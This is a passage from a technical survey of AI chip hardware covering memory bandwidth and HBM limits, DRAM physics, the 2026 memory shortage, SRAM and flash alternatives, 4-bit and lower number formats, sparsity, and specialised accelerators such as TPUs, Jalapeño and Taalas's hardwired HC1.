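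Small changes in the speed each user gets can also affect a chip's total output. In *AI Inference Overview*, SemiAnalysis measured 255 tokens per second from a B200 running the model DeepSeek V4 Pro when each user got 75, but only 117 when each user got 100. The B300, which has the same bandwidth but about 50% more memory, fell from 247 to 193. The extra memory may explain the smaller drop, although the two chips ran different software.

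### Bandwidth has almost kept up since 2022

Engineers call the long-standing gap between arithmetic and memory the memory wall. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. AI rarely uses 64-bit numbers, but an older Epoch AI study of machine-learning chips found a similar gap, with computing speed doubling every 2.3 years, memory bandwidth every 4.1 years and memory capacity every 4 years.

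Since then the gap has grown much more slowly, at least for a fixed number format:

| Chip | Year | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | 8-bit speed (10^15 operations per second) | Operations per byte to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 80 | 3.35 | 2 | 600 |
| H200 | 2024 | 141 | 4.8 | 2 | 420 |
| B200 | 2024 | 180 | 8 | 4.5 | 560 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 278 | 8 | 5 | 630 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 288 | 22 | 17.5 | 800 |

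From the H100 to Rubin, bandwidth grew by 60% a year and 8-bit computing speed by 72%. Part of the bandwidth increase came from using more silicon. Rubin has two logic dies instead of one and eight HBM stacks instead of five. Each of its stacks is also about four times as fast as the H100's.

Bandwidth also got cheaper. An H100 at $26,000 provides 129 megabytes per second per dollar, while a B200 at about $32,000 provides 250. This improvement is much faster than the 7.8% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found over 18 years, but it is based on only one change of chip generation.

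The total HBM bandwidth shipped with AI chips worldwide grows by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year, according to Epoch AI, while their total computing speed grows by a factor of about 3.4.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Comparing chips by their peak arithmetic can badly understate how much a new generation improves. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Nexithon Technologies reports that, by this index, a GB300 can do about 25 times as much agentic work as an H100, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times faster. In agentic work, a model carries out a long task in many steps and repeatedly consults a growing record of what it has done.

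The GB300 has only 2.4 times the H100's bandwidth and 3.5 times its memory. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the number of chips that work together. Nvidia links H100s in groups of 8 and GB300s in groups of 72, and each group needs only one copy of the model.

Kimi K2.6's weights, for example, take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, which leaves 17.5 gigabytes per chip for attention caches. A rack of GB300s has about 20,000 gigabytes, which leaves 271 gigabytes per chip. Reading all the weights once takes the eight H100s 19 milliseconds and the GB300 rack 0.9 milliseconds. Generating 50 tokens per second for a user allows only 20 milliseconds per token, so the H100s would have almost no time left to read caches.

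Group size alone also affects a chip's score on the index. A GB300 in a rack of 72 scores about 1.9 times as high as a B300 in a group of 8, though both use the same generation of silicon.

Li combined the index with chip sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Some of this extra growth cannot happen again. Kimi's weights take up only 2.5% of the memory in a GB300 rack, so spreading them over more chips would free little space, though larger models would benefit from this for longer.

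The index estimates performance from a model of the hardware, but Nvidia's published results are at least as favourable. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 served 57.5 AI agents at once in the AgentPerf benchmark, compared with 1.4 on an H200. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's measurements for the next generation, in which a Vera Rubin rack produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 rack. Rubin has less than three times the GB300's bandwidth, so the factor of 30 probably applies only at speeds that the older system can barely reach.

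Even if a GB300 costs twice as much as an H100, a 25-fold gain in capacity means a dollar buys about 12 times as much agentic work. In Epoch AI's series, which measures only arithmetic, the gain per dollar is 2.33-fold.

### Why DRAM cells are hard to shrink

A DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge on a capacitor, and a transistor connects the capacitor to a long wire shared by many cells. To read the bit, the chip first sets the wire to half the supply voltage and then opens the transistor. The charge spreads along the wire and changes its voltage by:

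signal = half the supply voltage × cell capacitance ÷ (cell capacitance + wire capacitance)

With a supply of 1 volt, a cell of 10 femtofarads (10^-14 farads) and a wire of 40 femtofarads, the signal is 0.1 volts. Halving the cell's capacitance would reduce the signal to 0.056 volts. An amplifier has to distinguish the signal from electrical noise and from its own random variation, so the cell's capacitance cannot shrink in proportion to its size.

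Capacitance depends on the area of the capacitor's plates and the thickness of the insulation between them. To keep the plate area as memory cells shrink, manufacturers build capacitors as cylinders dozens of times taller than they are wide. Taller cylinders are harder to etch and can lean against their neighbours. Thinner insulation would also increase capacitance, but it lets charge leak.

A DRAM cell must leak very little charge. A 10-femtofarad capacitor charged to 1 volt holds about 62,000 electrons, and a DRAM chip typically refreshes each cell, by rewriting it, every 64 milliseconds. To lose less than a tenth of its charge in that time, the cell must leak fewer than 100,000 electrons per second, a current of about 1.6 × 10^-14 amperes. Heat increases the leakage, so DRAM usually has to be refreshed twice as often above 85 °C.

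DRAM makers used to quadruple the capacity of a die every three to six years. According to Ma and Patterson, quadrupling the capacity of 2014's 8-gigabit dies will take more than ten years.

### Connections, stack height and energy

HBM avoids some of these difficulties by stacking dies, which adds capacity without smaller cells. It gets its bandwidth from a very large number of connections. Ma and Patterson list the figures for each generation:

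| Generation | Year | Connections per stack | Speed of each (gigabits per second) | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Most dies in a stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 12 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 12 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 16 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 16 |

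Bandwidth per stack rose 16-fold in 13 years, or 24% a year. Rubin's stacks each deliver about 2,750 gigabytes per second, which is more than the table's figure for HBM4.

HBM stacks sit beside the logic dies, so their wires have to cross the edge of a die, which engineers call the shoreline. Doubling the length and width of a die quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the shoreline, and links to other chips also need some of it. Nvidia's two-die GPUs already have four HBM stacks along each of two sides. More bandwidth has to come from packing the connections more tightly, running them faster or making the package larger.

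Stacks cannot grow much taller either. The HBM4 standard allows a height of 775 micrometres, about the thickness of an ordinary silicon wafer. A stack of 16 memory dies and a base die leaves less than 46 micrometres for each layer. Each added layer also increases the chance of a defect. If 99% of layers work, only 85% of 16-layer stacks do. Heat from the lower dies must pass through the upper ones, whose cells leak more charge as they warm up.

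Energy sets a tighter limit on bandwidth. In Ma and Patterson's approximate comparison, an HBM4 stack draws 40 watts while it delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second:

energy per bit = 40 ÷ (1.638 × 10^12 × 8) = 3 × 10^-12 joules

Fetching a 4-bit weight therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^-11 joules. Rubin uses about 6.6 × 10^-14 joules for a 4-bit operation at full speed, so one fetch takes as much energy as about 190 operations. Each user needs two operations per weight, so the chip has to serve more than 90 users at a time before it uses more energy on arithmetic than on fetching weights. This estimate leaves out the attention caches.

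At 3 × 10^-12 joules per bit, Rubin's full bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second takes about 540 watts, nearly a quarter of the chip's reported 2,300 watts. If all of that power went to memory, bandwidth could rise only 4.3-fold. HBM bandwidth would reach that limit in about seven years if it kept growing at its historical rate of 24% a year. To go further, the chip would need more power or less energy per bit.

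### Memory prices and the shortage of 2026

The fall in memory prices slowed after 2010. The research group AI Impacts calculated in 2020 that the price of a gigabyte of DRAM had fallen about tenfold every five years since 1957, or about 37% a year. After 2010 it fell about 15% a year, a rate at which a tenfold drop would take about 14 years.

Until recently, prices of ordinary memory were still following the slower trend. According to Ma and Patterson, the price per gigabyte of DDR4, a standard type of DRAM, fell to 0.54 times its 2022 level by 2025, or about 19% a year. HBM's price per gigabyte and price per unit of bandwidth, however, both rose 1.35-fold from 2023 to 2025.

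Ma and Patterson attribute the rise to the difficulty of making and packaging taller stacks with denser dies. HBM also needs more silicon; Micron, one of its three makers, has said that a gigabyte of HBM3E takes up about three times the wafer area of a gigabyte of ordinary DDR5. Scarcity probably accounts for part of the increase too. AI chip designers bought nearly all of the world's HBM in 2025, so the makers had little reason to lower prices.

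The prices of all kinds of memory rose sharply in 2026 because demand from AI had outgrown the factories and makers had moved production from ordinary memory to HBM. The rise was too sudden to be explained by the physics of DRAM cells. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) quotes a Micron executive who called the shortage the "most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years.

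Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three HBM makers as effectively sold out and expects memory to remain the bottleneck through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and lithography machines at SK Hynix. Makers can still expand production, though. Micron's estimates, which Epoch AI uses, put the HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. If prices rose by 16% between those two years, in line with the increase from 2023 to 2025, makers sold about two-thirds more memory in 2025.

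New factories should eventually reverse the 2026 increase in memory prices, but prices won't go back to falling the way they did in the last century. Ma and Patterson expect HBM to keep getting more expensive relative to ordinary DRAM after the shortage ends. The effect on chip prices is limited for now, because memory accounted for only about 16 cents of each dollar spent on AI chips in 2025. If memory prices tripled and chip designers passed on only the extra cost, AI chips would cost about 32% more.

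### Memory on top of logic

If the memory sat on top of the arithmetic circuits instead of beside them, connections could cover the whole surface of the die, and bits would travel a shorter distance. With a wire capacitance of 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre, sending a bit through one millimetre of wire at 0.7 volts takes about 10^-13 joules, a thirtieth of what HBM4 uses per bit. The memory cells and amplifiers also use energy, so the real saving would be smaller.

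The simplest version puts arithmetic into the base die of an ordinary HBM stack. Ma and Patterson estimate that this would cut the power needed to move data by a factor of two to three, with no change in bandwidth. If the energy per bit fell that much everywhere, the 4.3-fold headroom would become roughly 9- to 13-fold. A custom design with denser connections could also raise bandwidth. Ma and Patterson consider both designs more practical for large models than calculating inside the memory dies.

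Heat is the main obstacle, because the memory would sit directly on hot logic. Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic at a low voltage and clock speed, since decode needs few operations per byte. A chip like this would be good at decode but poor at prefill or training.

### Three-dimensional DRAM

Manufacturers would make three-dimensional DRAM by building many layers of cells on one wafer instead of stacking finished dies. Flash manufacturers made this change in the 2010s, and Ma and Patterson report that flash capacity still doubles every three years. A flash cell stores charge inside its transistor, but a DRAM cell also needs a capacitor. In three-dimensional DRAM the capacitor would lie on its side, which makes each cell longer, so manufacturers would need many layers before they gained any density.

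In 2025, researchers at Imec and Ghent University grew 120 pairs of silicon and silicon-germanium layers on a full-size wafer. The layers are a possible starting material for stacked DRAM cells, but they are far from a working memory. If manufacturers can build such cells, they could add bits without shrinking the capacitor. Bandwidth would not rise automatically, because the data would still have to leave through the same connections.

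### Flash as extra memory

Flash offers much more capacity straight away. High Bandwidth Flash, which Sandisk proposed and SK Hynix is helping to develop, would stack flash dies in the same way as HBM. Ma and Patterson compare one stack of each:

| | HBM4 | High Bandwidth Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 48 GB | 512 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s |
| Power | 40 watts | less than 80 watts |
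| Time before data arrives | 10–100 nanoseconds | thousands of nanoseconds |
| Smallest read | 32 bytes | 4,096 bytes |
| Write endurance | high | low |

Flash wears out with repeated writes. In the example of 100 Llama users on a B200, the new tokens alone add 0.8 gigabytes of attention cache per second. That would overwrite a 512-gigabyte stack about 49,000 times a year, and ordinary flash lasts a few thousand writes. High Bandwidth Flash therefore suits weights, which do not change while a model is in use, and documents that many users consult. It would make room for larger models but use up to twice as much energy per bit as HBM, so it would not relieve the energy limit on bandwidth.

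Ordinary flash drives already help with long conversations. As SemiAnalysis describes, the attention caches of AI agents can outgrow HBM, and operators then move them to cheaper DRAM or flash. Without this extra space, the chip has to discard old caches and repeat the prefill later.

Nexithon Technologies reports that the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius tested the method by running DeepSeek-V4-Pro on eight B300 chips for eight hours, with 512 coding sessions active at once. With HBM alone, 60% of the chips' prefill work went to recomputing caches they had already produced. With shared flash storage, the system generated 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour, and the share of successful requests that received a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. The result shows that adding cheap storage can avoid a lot of expensive computation, although WEKA sells such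 storage and other workloads may reuse less of their cache.

### Chips that hold the model in SRAM

Groq and Cerebras, two American chip companies, avoided DRAM by keeping the model's weights in SRAM on the logic chip. A Groq chip has about 230 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of around 80 terabytes per second, according to Caballo Compute's *InferBench*. The B200 has a tenth of that bandwidth but more than 700 times the memory. At 8 bits per weight, Llama 70B's weights alone take up 70 gigabytes, which would fill about 300 Groq chips.

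Cerebras makes each chip from an entire wafer. Its WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of SRAM and a bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second, about 2,600 times the B200's, according to youngju.dev (2026). The chip's peak is 1.25 × 10^17 sixteen-bit operations per second, which a program can reach with only 6 operations per byte. In 2024, Cerebras reported about 2,100 tokens per second for each user of Llama 3.1 70B, roughly ten times the ceiling of 220 in the B200 example. It used several wafers and speculative decoding, which would have made the B200 faster too.

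That speed comes at a high price per gigabyte. If a wafer costs $17,000, as Epoch AI assumes for the B200, each gigabyte of SRAM on the WSE-3 costs about $390. HBM on a B200 costs about $16 per gigabyte. The SRAM figure is somewhat overstated because the wafer's price also covers 900,000 processor cores. But SRAM has almost stopped shrinking, so its price per gigabyte is unlikely to fall far. Ma and Patterson report that both companies later had to add external DRAM because models became too large for the chips.

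SRAM may be more useful when it handles only part of the work. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia and Cerebras announced that they would pair GB300 chips for prefill with Cerebras's SRAM-based machines for decode. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues for mixed systems in general because AI agents vary widely in how much arithmetic they need per byte of bandwidth or memory. According to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026), the two companies have not yet released benchmarks or power figures. The combination could be worthwhile for customers who will pay for very fast answers, even if it produces fewer tokens per dollar than GB300s alone.

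## Shorter numbers and specialised digital circuits

Nvidia's best AI chip of 2022 could do about a thousand times as many operations per second as its best of 2012. Better transistors contributed only about a factor of 2.5, according to the company's chief scientist, Bill Dally. Most of the rest came from shorter numbers and from circuits that only multiply matrices, and designers have already achieved much of the speedup these two changes can offer.

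### A thousandfold gain in ten years

*Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compares the K20X of 2012, which did 3.94 × 10^12 operations per second on 32-bit numbers, with the H100, which reaches 4 × 10^15 on 8-bit numbers if it can skip half the multiplications because one of the numbers in each is zero. Dally split the gain into four factors. He extended the comparison to Blackwell in a lecture at the National University of Singapore, transcribed in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026).

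| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 (10 years) | K20X to Blackwell (12 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 13 |
| Better process nodes | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 | 2 |
| A second logic die | – | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The factor of 13 comes from dividing 5,000 by the other factors. The total of 5,000 agrees with Blackwell's specifications. The chip does 10^16 four-bit operations per second, or 2 × 10^16 when it skips zeros, and the higher rate is about 5,080 times the speed of the K20X.

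The breakdown is less certain than the total. Dally counts each of the first two halvings of the number format as a fourfold gain, because a multiplication then takes about a quarter of the energy, but the H100 runs 8-bit arithmetic only twice as fast as 16-bit. He also judges process nodes by performance per watt. Judging them by transistor count would attribute more of the gain to them, since the K20X had 7.1 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, and the matrix circuits needed the extra transistors. The breakdown leaves out price and power, which rose from 235 watts to 700. Del Sozzo and colleagues' trend for 16-bit arithmetic implies only about a 30-fold gain in performance per dollar over a decade.

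Between Blackwell and Rubin, the number format and the number of dies stayed the same, and 4-bit operations per joule rose only about 1.8-fold.

### Why short numbers are cheap

A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Ho and colleagues used this rule to convert their energy limit from 4 bits to 16. An adder's size grows in proportion to the number of bits, because it only has to line up the digits and carry.

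Dally's figures for an older 45-nanometre process fit this pattern well. A 32-bit integer multiplier is 12 times as large as an 8-bit one and uses 15.5 times the energy, close to the 16 times that the square rule predicts. A 32-bit adder is 3.8 times as large as an 8-bit one and uses 3.3 times the energy.

AI chips mostly use floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, a fraction and an exponent that sets the scale. To multiply two of them, the circuit multiplies the fractions and adds the exponents. The fraction has 24 bits in a 32-bit number and 11 bits in FP16, so by the square rule the 32-bit multiplier should need 4.8 times the area, compared with 4.7 times in Dally's figures.

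Shorter numbers also take less energy to move. On the same 45-nanometre process, reading 32 bits from a small SRAM takes 5 picojoules, more than the 3.7 picojoules for multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers. Reading 32 bits from DRAM takes 640 picojoules. The energy for these reads falls only in proportion to the number of bits.

### How four bits can be enough

A 4-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. Apart from the sign, it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The weights in a language model vary much more than that, so the chip stores a scale factor with each group of numbers and multiplies by it afterwards.

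Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 3.0 and the whole layer shares one scale factor of 0.5, so that 3.0 is stored as 6. A weight of 0.12 then becomes 0.24, which rounds to 0. If that weight is the largest in its own small group, the group can have a scale factor of 0.02. The weight is then stored as 6, and a neighbour of 0.05 becomes 2.5, which rounds to 2 or 3.

Nvidia's NVFP4 format stores an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 4-bit numbers, so each number takes 4.5 bits in total. An older format, MXFP4, shares a factor among 32 numbers and takes 4.25 bits, but its scale factors can only be powers of two. The scale is therefore often too large, and the highest available values go unused. NVFP4 also has one factor for the whole matrix, which keeps the 8-bit factors within range.

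Dally also recommends clipping, which means choosing a scale too small for the few largest numbers and recording them as the maximum the scale allows. This causes large errors in those numbers but reduces the errors in all the others. He estimates that the best scale makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6.

### Training in four bits

Running a finished model in 4 bits is easier than training one in 4 bits, because training adds up millions of tiny corrections that rounding can wipe out. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes Nvidia's largest published test of 4-bit training. Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, once mainly in NVFP4 and once in 8-bit numbers. The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of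 knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did slightly better in mathematics and about three percentage points worse in coding.

The training needed several precautions. The researchers rounded gradients (the corrections to the weights) up or down at random, with odds that kept the average correct. For example, 2.4 has a 60% chance of becoming 2 and a 40% chance of becoming 3. Before rounding some of the numbers, they also mixed them together in groups of 16 to spread out extreme values. A single 16 among fifteen zeros becomes sixteen values of 4 or −4, which are much easier to store in 4 bits.

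Some of the model stayed in longer formats. Training failed when every linear layer (the layers that multiply by the weights) used 4 bits, so the researchers kept 16% of them at 16 bits, along with the attention calculations. This reduces the gain in speed. A GB200 does 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast as 16-bit, and 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast. If 16% of the work stays at 16 bits, then:

time = 0.16 + 0.84 ÷ 4 = 0.37 of the 16-bit time

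Training entirely in 8 bits would take half as long as in 16 bits. Switching from 8 bits to 4 makes training 35% faster rather than twice as fast, because some layers stay in 16 bits. On a GB300, where 4-bit arithmetic is six times as fast as 16-bit, the gain is 67%. Nvidia's tests suggest that fewer layers need 16 bits than these figures assume, which would raise both gains.

### From four bits to one

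A 1-bit number can only be +1 or −1, so multiplying two of them takes a single gate. The square rule implies that 1-bit arithmetic circuits should be 16 times smaller than 4-bit ones, but the chip still has to add up the results. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives transistor counts which imply that a 4-bit multiplier needs roughly 255 transistors and the matching adder about 160. Removing the multiplier and keeping the adder would make the circuit only 2.6 times smaller. A narrower adder would shrink it further, so a reasonable guess for the maximum gain in arithmetic is a factor of about 4.

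Models also get worse with fewer bits. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at different precisions and found that rounding acts like a loss of parameters (weights):

effective parameters = parameters × (1 − e^(−bits/γ))³

This is a simplified version in which the weights, the activations (the numbers that pass between layers) and the attention cache all have the same number of bits and the same sensitivity γ. Kumar and colleagues fitted a separate γ for each. With a γ of 2 bits, chosen only for illustration, the formula gives:

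| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Effective parameters per dollar if cost is proportional to bits (8 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 65% | 1.37 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.07 |
| 1 | 6% | 0.51 |

In this example, a 2-bit model has to be 2.6 times as large as a 4-bit model to perform as well, and the extra size costs more than the shorter numbers save. If cost were instead proportional to the square of the number of bits, 2 bits would be 56% more cost-effective than 4. The best precision therefore depends on the hardware as well as the model. Kumar and colleagues warned that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times larger.

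The largest model in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) had 1.7 billion parameters, and most of the rounding was to integers. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that the earlier paper's formula fits short floating-point formats poorly. It also finds that, at low precision, adding training data eventually makes a model worse, though this happens later if the model is larger or fewer numbers share each scale factor.

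Better training methods have moved the optimum down to about 4 bits, but not clearly below it. *QuEST* (2025) describes a method that works with weights and activations of as little as 1 bit. Among models that take up the same memory, 4 bits gave the best result once there was enough training data, and large models needed less than the usual 20 tokens per parameter to reach that point. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) offers some hope for shorter formats. In its mathematical model of training, rounding need not set a lower limit on the error if the network gets wider and trains for longer, but the error then falls more slowly per unit of computation.

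Dally thinks chips can go "quite a bit less than four bits" and hints that future Nvidia GPUs will. He also favours storing numbers as logarithms. Multiplying them then takes only an addition, and in a 4-bit example their worst rounding error is 9%, compared with 13% for floating point and 33% for integers. Adding them is harder, although a chip can delay most of the conversion from logarithms until the end of a long sum. For now, going from 4 bits to 1 would make arithmetic about 4 times cheaper, but the evidence on training suggests that models would have to be larger, which would offset most of the saving.

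### Skipping zeros

Many of a trained model's weights are close to zero. In 2015, Dally and Song Han showed that they could remove most of a neural network's connections without losing accuracy if they retrained the rest. Turning this into faster hardware took years, because the remaining weights are irregularly placed and finding them takes time and energy. One of Nvidia's test chips multiplied all the non-zero numbers together and sorted out the results afterwards, which Dally now calls almost exactly the wrong approach.

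The method that worked forces the zeros into a pattern. In every group of four weights, the developer keeps two and sets the others to zero, then retrains the model. The chip stores the two weights and their positions, picks out the matching inputs and does half as many multiplications. Nvidia's chips have supported this since 2020. Keeping one weight in four would double the speed again, but only for models that can lose three-quarters of their weights, and short number formats have already removed much of the redundancy in each weight.

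### What control circuits cost

Before a chip can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, work out what it means and collect the numbers. On a GPU this takes about 30 picojoules, by Dally's 45-nanometre figures, while a single 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5. The first Tensor Cores did 64 of these steps with one instruction, at a cost of 110 picojoules for the arithmetic:

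one step per instruction: (30 + 1.5) ÷ 2 = 15.8 picojoules per operation

64 steps per instruction: (30 + 110) ÷ 128 = 1.1 picojoules per operation

The 14-fold saving is close to the 12.5-fold saving in Dally's breakdown. He puts the instruction overhead on current GPUs at about 11%, so a chip with no instructions would use only about a tenth less energy for matrix arithmetic.

Ho and colleagues count about 148,000 transistors per 16-bit operation on the H100, against 4,800 in a bare multiplier. This gap suggests more room for improvement than there probably is, because many of the extra transistors store and move data or handle other number formats, and a transistor that doesn't switch uses little energy. A more specialised chip could leave out some of the extra transistors, which would reduce the chip's area more than its power use.

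Even a very specialised chip spends a lot of energy moving data. In an experimental accelerator from Nvidia's research group, arithmetic took 47% of the energy, and most of the rest went on reading, writing and moving numbers. A later version, made on a 5-nanometre process, did 9.6 × 10^13 four-bit operations per joule when half its inputs were zero. That is more than six times Rubin's figure, but the test chip has no DRAM or network links, and it reached this efficiency at only 0.46 volts.

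The circuits are slow at low voltage. At the chip's lowest clock speed of 152 megahertz, matching Blackwell's 4-bit speed would take about 4,900 square millimetres of these circuits, three times the area of Blackwell's logic dies. The extra silicon might be worth buying, since logic is a small part of a chip's price. The design is therefore evidence that digital chips can still become several times more efficient without better transistors.

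### GPUs, TPUs and other programmable accelerators

Google's TPU does its arithmetic in a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours. In a grid 128 units wide, the chip can read a number from memory once and use it 128 times. Amazon's Trainium has a similar grid. Tensor Cores reuse numbers in smaller blocks, which makes a GPU more flexible but requires it to move more data.

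On paper, the two kinds of chip are very similar. Five of Google's TPU v5e chips together have almost exactly the same 16-bit speed as one H100, the same 80 gigabytes of memory and 22% more memory bandwidth, according to specifications in *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

According to Epoch AI's figures, the TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, and Trainium2 delivers 1.9 times as much. Wccftech similarly reports that Blackwell costs twice as much as Google's and Amazon's chips. Profit margins can explain these gaps even if Google's and Amazon's circuits are no better than Nvidia's. The B200's estimated margin implies that its production cost is roughly a fifth of its price. If Nvidia sold the GB300 for a fifth of its present price, it would deliver about twice as much performance per dollar as the TPU v6e.

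Golden and colleagues also tested several accelerators, mostly on real hardware. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, when few users share a chip.

| Chip | Time per token (H100 = 1) | Power while idle (share of maximum) | Power during decode (share of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 20% | 50–60% |
| SambaNova SN-40 | 0.49 | 40% | 75% |
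| Groq | 0.30 | – | – |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 0.23 | 80% | 100% |

The study measured SambaNova's power on the previous model, the SN-30. The specialised chips are two to four times faster for a single user, but they have to stay busy to be efficient. A Cerebras system matches the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s only if it is in use at least 34% of the time. With larger groups of users, H100s, TPUs and AMD's GPUs offered better trade-offs between speed and energy. The study did not cover Trainium, measure the TPU's power or compare prices.

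Software was a bigger obstacle than the hardware. Getting a Llama model to run on nine racks of Groq chips took about a year and a half, and even then only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand worked. Groq and SambaNova each support a few hundred of the more than 3,000 operations in PyTorch, the standard programming library for AI. Nvidia's customers are therefore paying partly for its advantage in software.

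OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, suggests how much a new design can gain while staying programmable. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) compares it with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on three models. At the most efficient settings, Jalapeño handled 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt. Its fastest output for a single user was 2.7 to 4.1 times faster. OpenAI ran the tests itself and used the chips' rated power rather than measured power.

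Jalapeño's efficiency advantage is about as large as the gain from one generation of GPUs. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño was 1.7 times as efficient as the GB300, and Ibarra and colleagues' early results for Rubin show a roughly twofold gain on the same model at moderate speeds. OpenAI planned to start using Jalapeño by the end of 2026, when Rubin was already in production.

### Models wired into silicon

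Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, gave up almost all programmability in its HC1 chip. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B are built into the chip's circuits, so it never has to fetch them from memory. Users can change the context length and add small adjustments to the weights, but the chip cannot run another model.

The HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports 15,000 to 16,000 on ordinary questions in the public demonstration, which roughly confirms that speed. Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, written by a Taalas contractor, gives about 2,000 for Cerebras and 600 for Groq on the same model. The chip draws about 200 watts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026).

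Taalas compares this with Nvidia's H200 and gets 73 times the speed at a tenth of the power, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). That would mean 1/730 of the energy per token, but a GPU that serves one user leaves most of its capacity unused. Suppose an H200 serves 1,000 users, each with 1,500 tokens of attention cache. At each step it reads 8 gigabytes of weights and 98 gigabytes of cache, which takes 22 milliseconds at full bandwidth, so it produces about 45,000 tokens per second. At the 30% of peak bandwidth that Epoch AI measured on other chips, it would produce about 14,000.

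At 700 watts, the busy H200 uses 16 to 51 millijoules per token. The HC1 uses 12 millijoules if 17,000 tokens per second is the output of the whole chip. In that case, the H200 uses 1.3 to 4 times as much energy per token, and the HC1's main advantage is speed for each user.

The saving on hardware could be larger. Bajic, Taalas's chief executive, claims in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the HC1 costs one-twentieth as much to build as existing systems. He has an interest in promoting the chip, but the claim has a plausible basis, because the HC1 needs neither HBM nor advanced packaging, which together made up 78% of spending on AI chip parts at the end of 2025. The HC1 uses 53 billion transistors in total for its 8 billion weights, or fewer than 7 per weight, whereas SRAM would need 18 just to store a 3-bit weight.

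Model size is the main limit. A model with a trillion weights would fill 125 chips like the HC1, which together would have about as much silicon as the logic dies in a rack of 72 GB200s. The target for the next version, the HC2, is about 20 billion weights. If each chip holds that many, the same model would need 50.

Accuracy is another problem. Taalas rounded the model's weights to 3 and 6 bits after training, and Bajic and Kaitchup acknowledge that this made the answers worse. Kumar and colleagues' results help to explain why. They found that rounding a finished model does more damage the more data it was trained on, and Llama's developers trained the 8-billion-weight model on about 100 times as many tokens per weight as the usual guideline recommends. The HC2 will use 4-bit floating-point numbers.

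Liu and colleagues designed a wired-in version of GPT-oss 120B, a much larger model. Building a separate circuit for each weight would take 176,000 square millimetres of silicon and $6 billion of masks, so they store the weights in the chip's wiring instead. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values. Rather than multiply each input by its own weight, the circuit routes all inputs with the same weight to one place, adds them up and multiplies once:

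a × x₁ + a × x₂ + a × x₃ = a × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

For each output, 16 multipliers can replace 2,880. The routing is in the upper layers of wiring, which don't need EUV light, so all 16 chips in the system can use the same expensive EUV masks.

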